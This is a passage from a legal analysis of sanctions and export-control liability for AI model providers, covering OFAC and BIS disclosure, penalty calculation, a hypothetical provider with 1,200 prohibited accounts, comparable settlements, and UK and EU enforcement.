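In July 2024, Steptoe found no clear BIS guidance on when a model's answer falls under the EAR. *Just Security* found none in 2025, and that December Bloomfield and colleagues were still asking for guidance on testing. The main BIS measures of 2026 do not provide this guidance. The June letters dealt with access to two models, and the November rule deals with computing power.

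In the meantime, a provider can follow voluntary federal guidelines on AI risk, which Steptoe suggests may help it show regulators that its compliance programme is reasonable. That could reduce a penalty but would not make an unlicensed export lawful.

OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 for general authorisations that would let companies test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying each time. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a licence exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR. These would cover approved organisations working with experts from low-risk countries, and the organisations would have to screen staff, keep records and accept audits. There is a good case for this, because the information would stay within a small group of vetted people and the alternative is to release models with less testing.

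A safe harbour for answers to the public would be harder to design. *Just Security* argues that the government cannot expect zero failures, since filters are imperfect and users can get around them. A rule might protect a provider that filters the most sensitive subjects, tests its filters regularly and reports serious failures. But Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the fear of liability gives companies a reason to test their models carefully, and a generous safe harbour would weaken that incentive. Fixed conditions would also become outdated quickly, because a filter that is adequate for one model may not be for the next. The agencies would also have to decide whether the protection still holds when a provider has met every condition but a controlled answer reaches a weapons laboratory.

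## Disclosure, penalties and the enforcement record

Even a provider with careful location checks and good filters will sometimes find that it has served someone it should have refused. An employee might notice a group of accounts logging in from Iran, or a bank might reject a customer's payment. How the provider responds to the violation can change the penalty by a factor of ten or more.

### Stopping the service and counting the violations

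The provider should stop the service at once and close both the account and the gap that let the user in. It should then suspend the automatic deletion of records. Since March 2025, OFAC has required companies to keep records of transactions covered by its rules for ten years, but some AI services delete conversations after a month. Old conversations may also help the provider by showing, for example, that a user in Tehran only translated letters, which OFAC licenses, and that serving them therefore broke no rule.

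The next step is to find out how many other users got through. According to OFAC (2026), TradeStation, an online broker in Florida, discovered in June 2022 that its blocks on sanctioned places had failed. It compared past trades with the network addresses they came from and found 481 trades by users in Iran, Syria and Crimea. An AI provider could compare its login and payment records in the same way, but it would also have to sort the users it found by what they had used the model for.

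### Whether to tell OFAC

Companies must report blocked property and rejected transactions to OFAC, but they generally have no duty to disclose their own past violations. They have a strong incentive to do so, because OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009) cut the starting penalty by at least half for a voluntary self-disclosure. Companies can file one through an online portal that opened on 6 February, according to OFAC's *Launch of Voluntary Self-Disclosure Portal* (2026). Orrick's *OFAC launches voluntary self-disclosure portal for potential sanctions violations* (2026) explains that OFAC generally wants a detailed report within 180 days of the first notice, so a provider can give notice before it finishes investigating.

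OFAC gives this credit only to companies that tell it something it would not otherwise have learned. A provider can lose the credit in several ways:

- A bank rejects an Iranian customer's payment and reports it to OFAC, as it must. The provider's own notice then doesn't count, even if it arrived before the bank's.
- Another federal, state or local agency has already discovered the violation, or a similar one from the same pattern.
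- The provider gives the information in reply to a subpoena or in an application for a licence.
- An employee makes the report without authority from senior management.
- The report is misleading, or still materially incomplete after the provider has supplemented it.

Employees also have a reason to report violations before their company does. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network runs a whistleblower programme that covers sanctions, and on 10 September 2026 it invited tips about Iran, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Operation Economic Outcast Strikes Iran’s Global Terrorist Proxy Network*. Tips that lead to penalties above $1 million qualify for awards. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) says that a proposed rule would set awards at 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, with a waiting period in which the company could assess and disclose the problem. Under that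 rule, an engineer who had noticed the Iranian logins could receive up to about $420,000 from a $1.4 million penalty.

If the provider's investigation shows that every user was exempt or licensed, it has nothing to disclose. The decision is harder when the law is unclear, as it is for a general chatbot in Iran. Disclosure invites an OFAC investigation that may take years and cost more than the penalty. But a provider that stays silent risks a bank, employee or hacker revealing the logins, and OFAC then rejecting its reading of the licence.

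### Telling the other authorities

Disclosure to one authority does not reliably earn credit with another. If the provider finds that its Irish subsidiary has been serving the Moscow engineering company from American servers, and that some of the answers contained controlled turbine data, the group would have to consider disclosing the service to OFAC, the data to BIS and both to the Irish authorities.

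BIS has its own disclosure procedure. In September 2024 it revised its penalty guidelines so that deliberately not disclosing a significant violation can increase the penalty. Staying silent is therefore riskier with BIS than with OFAC. If anyone in the company broke the rules wilfully, its lawyers also have to consider the Justice Department, which brings the criminal cases.

In Britain, the provider would report a breach to the body that enforces the rule it broke. In the EU, disclosure may not be entirely voluntary. Article 6b of Regulation 833/2014 requires people and companies to give their national authority any information that would help it apply the regulation, within two weeks. Read literally, that includes information about a company's own breach. A company might object that nobody can force it to incriminate itself, but ignoring the deadline on that basis would be risky.

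### How OFAC sets a penalty

OFAC can close a violation case without action, send a private cautionary letter, or publish a finding of violation without a fine. If it decides on a fine, it first calculates a base penalty according to whether the case is "egregious", meaning particularly serious, and whether the company disclosed it.

In deciding whether a case is egregious, OFAC gives the most weight to wilful or reckless conduct and management's awareness of it. It also considers the harm to the sanctions programme and the company's size and sophistication. The standard seems fairly high. OFAC had warned TradeStation about its location blocking in a cautionary letter earlier in 2021 and found that the company had failed to take even minimal care, but still classed the case as non-egregious.

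The maximum penalty under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most sanctions programmes, is $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC (2025) set the dollar figure in January 2025. The government normally raises it every year, but a White House budget office memorandum, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (Vought, 2026), cancelled the increase. According to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*, a government shutdown had prevented publication of the price data needed to calculate it. OFAC still used $377,700 in a settlement of October 2026. BIS's maximum follows the same formula with a slightly lower fixed amount, $374,474.

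The two facts produce four base penalties:

- **Non-egregious and disclosed:** half the value of the transaction, up to $188,850 per violation.
- **Non-egregious and not disclosed:** an amount from a fixed schedule, which starts at $1,000 for any transaction worth less than $1,000 and rises to $377,700.
- **Egregious and disclosed:** half the statutory maximum.
- **Egregious and not disclosed:** the full statutory maximum.

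OFAC then generally reduces the base penalty by 25 to 40 per cent if a company cooperated substantially but did not disclose the violation, and by up to 25 per cent for a first violation. It also adjusts the penalty for other factors, including the state of the compliance programme, what the company fixed, and whether OFAC would probably have licensed the conduct.

### A provider with 1,200 prohibited accounts

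Suppose that 1,200 small businesses in Iran each paid a provider $20 a month for ten months to use its chatbot for bookkeeping, and that no licence covered this. The provider received $240,000. That is 1,200 violations of $200 each if every account counts as one violation, or 12,000 of $20 each if every monthly payment does.

| OFAC's finding | Base penalty, counted by account | Base penalty, counted by monthly payment |
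|---|---|---|
| Non-egregious, disclosed | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Non-egregious, not disclosed | $1.2 million | $12 million |
| Egregious, disclosed | $226.6 million | $2.27 billion |
| Egregious, not disclosed | $453.2 million | $4.53 billion |

Disclosure would reduce this provider's penalty by far more than the usual 50 per cent. The schedule sets a penalty of at least $1,000 for each undisclosed violation, however little the customer paid, so disclosure cuts the penalty by a factor of ten or a hundred for a business with thousands of small transactions. Even with the largest standard reductions for cooperation and a first violation, the $1.2 million penalty for undisclosed violations would fall only to $420,000.

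Disclosure greatly reduced the base penalty for daVinci Payments, a company that issued prepaid reward cards. It had no adequate way of locating cardholders and processed 12,391 redemptions worth $549,134.89 for people who seemed to be in sanctioned places, Global Relay reports. Because daVinci disclosed the redemptions, its base penalty was about $275,000. Without disclosure, at $1,000 per redemption, it would have been at least $12.4 million.

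The penalty also depends on how OFAC counts violations, and OFAC has not said how it would count the use of a model. It counted TradeStation's violations by trade and one consultant's by meeting, which suggests that it could count each conversation as a violation. With 100 conversations per account, the base penalty for an undisclosed, non-egregious case would be $120 million. OFAC's guidelines call for a proportionate response, so a penalty anywhere near that is very unlikely for $240,000 of subscriptions. A provider could also be penalized for free accounts, because OFAC can use the market value of the service or the benefit to the user when there is no price.

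The figures for egregious cases are theoretical for the same reason, but they give OFAC great bargaining power. The provider's case could be classed as egregious if, for example, its managers had seen a report on the Iranian logins and decided to keep the revenue.

### The nearest settlements

As of early December 2026, no public penalty seems to concern access to an AI model or its outputs. The closest precedents involve software, cloud services and other online businesses.

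| Settlement with OFAC | What sanctioned users received | What went wrong | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, July 2020 | Online orders | Screening missed addresses such as "Krimea" | $134,523 |
| SAP, April 2021 | Software and cloud subscriptions | No blocking by network address | $2,132,174 |
| Microsoft, April 2023 | Software licences and related services | Incomplete information from resellers | $2,980,265 |
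| Exodus, December 2025 | Support for a cryptocurrency wallet | Staff recommended VPNs to users in Iran | $3,103,360 |
| TradeStation, March 2026 | Online share trading | Two location blocks failed unnoticed | $1,110,661 |
| A US resident, September 2026 | Business advice | Deliberate conduct | $1,427,230 |
| Extreme Networks, October 2026 | Network equipment, software and subscriptions | Staff missed or ignored signs of the real customer | $1,529,685 |

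Amazon's case is close in size to the hypothetical one. The orders were worth about $269,000 and the company paid half that amount, although the statutory maximum penalty was more than $1 billion.

SAP, the German business-software company, is the best precedent for a hosted model because part of its case concerned people in Iran using software that stayed on American servers. According to the Justice Department, SAP's cloud companies let about 2,360 users in Iran reach services in the United States, and SAP released software and updates to users in Iran more than 20,000 times. SAP's own auditors had warned for years that it did not check where downloads went. SAP paid more than $8 million in total, including payments to the Justice Department and BIS. OFAC clearly considers remote use capable of being a service to Iran, regardless of how BIS treats it under export rules.

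Microsoft's settlement shows the risks for providers that sell through resellers. The resellers did not always give Microsoft the end customer's name, and Microsoft's screening missed names in Cyrillic and some companies owned by blocked persons. Some employees of its Russian subsidiary also helped customers get around the checks. The services ran on servers in the United States and Ireland, as the hypothetical provider's do.

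TradeStation's two location checks failed for more mundane reasons. New software for its mobile app caused one check to read the address of TradeStation's own American server instead of the user's. An AI provider could easily repeat that mistake if its phone app sends requests through an intermediate server. In June 2021 an employee switched off the other check to install an update and forgot to switch it on again. A subscription to daily alerts then lapsed, and for eight months nobody asked why the alerts had stopped. TradeStation earned less than $2,000 from the trades, but the base penalty was $2.2 million because the trades were worth $4.4 million. OFAC halved that penalty.

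Location data can also count against a company that collects it and does not act on it. OFAC found that ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange that settled in 2025, had actual or constructive knowledge of where its users were because it held their network addresses (DLA Piper, 2026). ShapeShift had stopped operating and had little money, so it paid only $750,000. Exodus's support staff went further. According to OFAC (2025), they knew about the sanctions and in some cases told users in Iran to hide their location. An AI provider whose automated support assistant gave the same advice would have a hard case to defend.

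### Advice as a prohibited service

The September 2026 settlement is the best evidence of how OFAC might treat a model's business advice. Mr. Sanctions' *OFAC Update, Part 3* (2026) describes how the resident, a co-founder of one of Iran's leading software companies, joined 19 virtual meetings about matters such as sales, accounting and strategy. OFAC treated this participation as management consulting. It also counted 16 dividend payments into US banks and four purchases of property in Iran, for a total of 39 violations.

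OFAC found the case egregious and undisclosed, so the base penalty was the full maximum of $14,730,300. The resident paid about a tenth of that, even though their first reply to OFAC's subpoena was incomplete. OFAC (2026) also announced a $3,777,000 settlement in February with an individual who had managed four Syrian property companies. The settlement was exactly half the current maximum penalty for the 20 violations.

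A model that reviews an Iranian company's sales plan gives it help similar to the consultant's, but the consultant knew the companies, had a stake in them and understood the sanctions, while a provider may know nothing about the customer. This difference mainly affects the size of the penalty, not whether serving a customer in Iran was a violation. The comparison also rests on a settlement, which is not a court ruling and, under OFAC's guidelines, is not a final determination that a violation occurred.

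### A false customer name

Extreme Networks sells artificial intelligence and cloud networking products, but its settlement concerned routing switches, power supplies, software and cloud subscriptions. Between 2018 and 2022, its Russian subsidiary sold these to a missile maker owned by a blocked state company and recorded a different factory as the customer.

Mr. Sanctions' *Extreme Networks Settles with OFAC for $1,529,685 for Apparent Violations* (2026) lists the warning signs that the American compliance team missed. Seven of the nine orders carried the missile maker's email or office address. When the team asked a distributor for the customer's website, it twice received the missile maker's. The team also approved an account on the customer portal although the applicant had never answered its questions. OFAC treated the case as egregious because of this reckless disregard, even though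 Extreme had disclosed the apparent violations. The company paid nearly $170,000 per violation, compared with about $2,300 for TradeStation. A fine under a separate agreement with the Justice Department covers part of Extreme's settlement.

Export-control penalties can be much larger. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay a total of more than $140 million for supplying a Chinese military university that was on the Entity List and ordered under another name. A provider that accepts an evasive answer from a business customer because the contract is valuable repeats the mistake that hurt both companies.

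A company remains responsible for sanctions violations that result from data it buys from a vendor. In October 2026 Bank of America agreed to pay $11,662,930 for 475 apparent violations. Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026) attributes some of them to a vendor's directory that included blocked banks. An AI provider that buys its location database is in a similar position.

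### Sanctioned users and banned accounts

Governments have punished some users of AI directly. On 31 December 2024 OFAC sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that it linked to Russian military intelligence. OFAC said the centre had used generative AI to write disinformation for a large network of imitation news sites, and had built its own server for AI tools to avoid hosting companies that might block it. The listing bars American providers from serving the centre, but such a ban has little effect on a group that runs open-weight models on its own machine.

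AI companies publish reports on accounts they have closed. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported closing accounts linked to five state-backed hacking groups, including North Korea's Kimsuky, which OFAC had sanctioned in November 2023. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that the International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian propaganda outfit that OFAC had sanctioned in 2020, had used OpenAI's models to write and translate articles. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to obtain and keep remote jobs at American technology companies.

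These reports seem to describe services to people whom American companies are barred from serving. They do not prove a violation by the provider in each case, because analysts infer who is behind an account from patterns of behaviour. But a user's false name is not usually a defence for the provider, and no public penalty followed. OFAC may have decided that punishing companies that find and expose such users would discourage them from looking. That would be sensible, though OFAC has not announced such a policy.

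A provider that publishes a report revealing a violation before notifying OFAC can lose credit for voluntary disclosure, because any agency that reads the report has then discovered the violation. Publication does not itself count as voluntary disclosure to OFAC. A provider should therefore notify OFAC before it publishes, and before or at the same time as it briefs the FBI.

### Enforcement in Britain and the EU

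British authorities can also impose civil penalties without proof of intent. In March 2026 the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation fined the Irish subsidiary of a US technology company £390,000, according to Ashurst's *Russia Sanctions Tracker* (2026). The subsidiary had told a British bank to make two payments, totalling £635,618.75, to a company owned by a sanctioned person. Instructing the bank was enough for this to count as conduct in the United Kingdom. In May the office fined the London branch of a German bank £165,000 over two payments totalling the same amount. Both companies had disclosed the payments, and both settled. Law360's *Citi Fine Warns Firms To Stress-Test Sanctions Controls* reports that Citibank was also fined, and that lawyers think this shows the enforcer will punish serious breaches even when they are unintentional.

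These fines concern payments, so they are weak evidence of how OTSI would treat a software service. When OTSI began work in October 2024, its maximum fine was £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever was greater. If 1,200 cheap accounts were treated as one breach, the limit would be £1 million, a small fraction of the American maximum. British prosecutors also bring criminal cases. In April 2026 the National Crime Agency charged a man over an allegedly prohibited transfer of £200,000.

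The EU has no equivalent of OFAC, so the consequences of a breach vary by member state. Directive 2024/1226 narrows the differences by requiring every member state to make intentional breaches of EU sanctions a crime. States had to pass laws to do this by May 2025, and several were late. The maximum prison term for supplying banned services worth at least €100,000 must be at least five years. The maximum fine for companies must be at least 5 per cent of worldwide turnover or €40 million. States need not criminalise breaches worth less than €10,000, though linked sales can be counted together.

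Staff of the Irish subsidiary could face prosecution if they knew that the 1,200 accounts belonged to Russian companies. If nobody knew, the directive would not require a criminal charge for providing the service. Serious negligence is enough for a charge only when military or dual-use items are involved, which could include controlled technology in a chatbot's answer. An honest mistake in providing a chatbot therefore carries less legal risk in the EU than in the United States, but a deliberate sale could cost a large company far more than most OFAC settlements and send its managers to prison.

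### Why there are no AI cases yet

One explanation is that settlements take years. SAP settled more than three years after its violations ended, TradeStation nearly four, and Extreme Networks more than four and a half. The September consultant settled five years after the last of the violations. Amazon and Bank of America were quicker, at less than two years. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, and even a large violation in 2024 might well not have produced a settlement yet. Since April 2024 the government has had ten years, instead of five, to act on most sanctions violations, so it can still bring a case over the first commercial chatbots in the 2030s.

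Some cases may also have ended privately. The public learned of the cautionary letter that TradeStation received in 2021 only because the company violated the rules again. OFAC could have sent similar letters to AI providers.

Good compliance explains part of the enforcement record. The large American providers refuse service to more countries than the law requires, which prevents many violations. But compliance doesn't explain the whole record well, because there is a resale market for access and the providers themselves have reported North Korean and Iranian users.

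Poor detection seems more important. Amazon, SAP, Microsoft, TradeStation and Extreme Networks all disclosed their violations, so the public record mostly covers companies that looked for problems and reported them. A provider that never compares its login records with its list of embargoed places will have nothing to disclose, and OFAC has no easy way to see those records. A case would most likely start with a whistleblower or a rejected payment, and free accounts involve no payments.

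OFAC plausibly gives private users low priority, since the sums are tiny and it licenses some of the same uses. That is less plausible for business customers in Iran, because OFAC called Iran-related enforcement a top priority when it announced the September settlement and promised that its aggressive campaign would continue. For export controls on answers, the lack of guidance is probably a larger obstacle to enforcement than low priority, because BIS would have to prove that a particular answer contained controlled technology. When the Commerce Department acted in June 2026, it ordered a provider to stop future access and sought no penalty for past answers.
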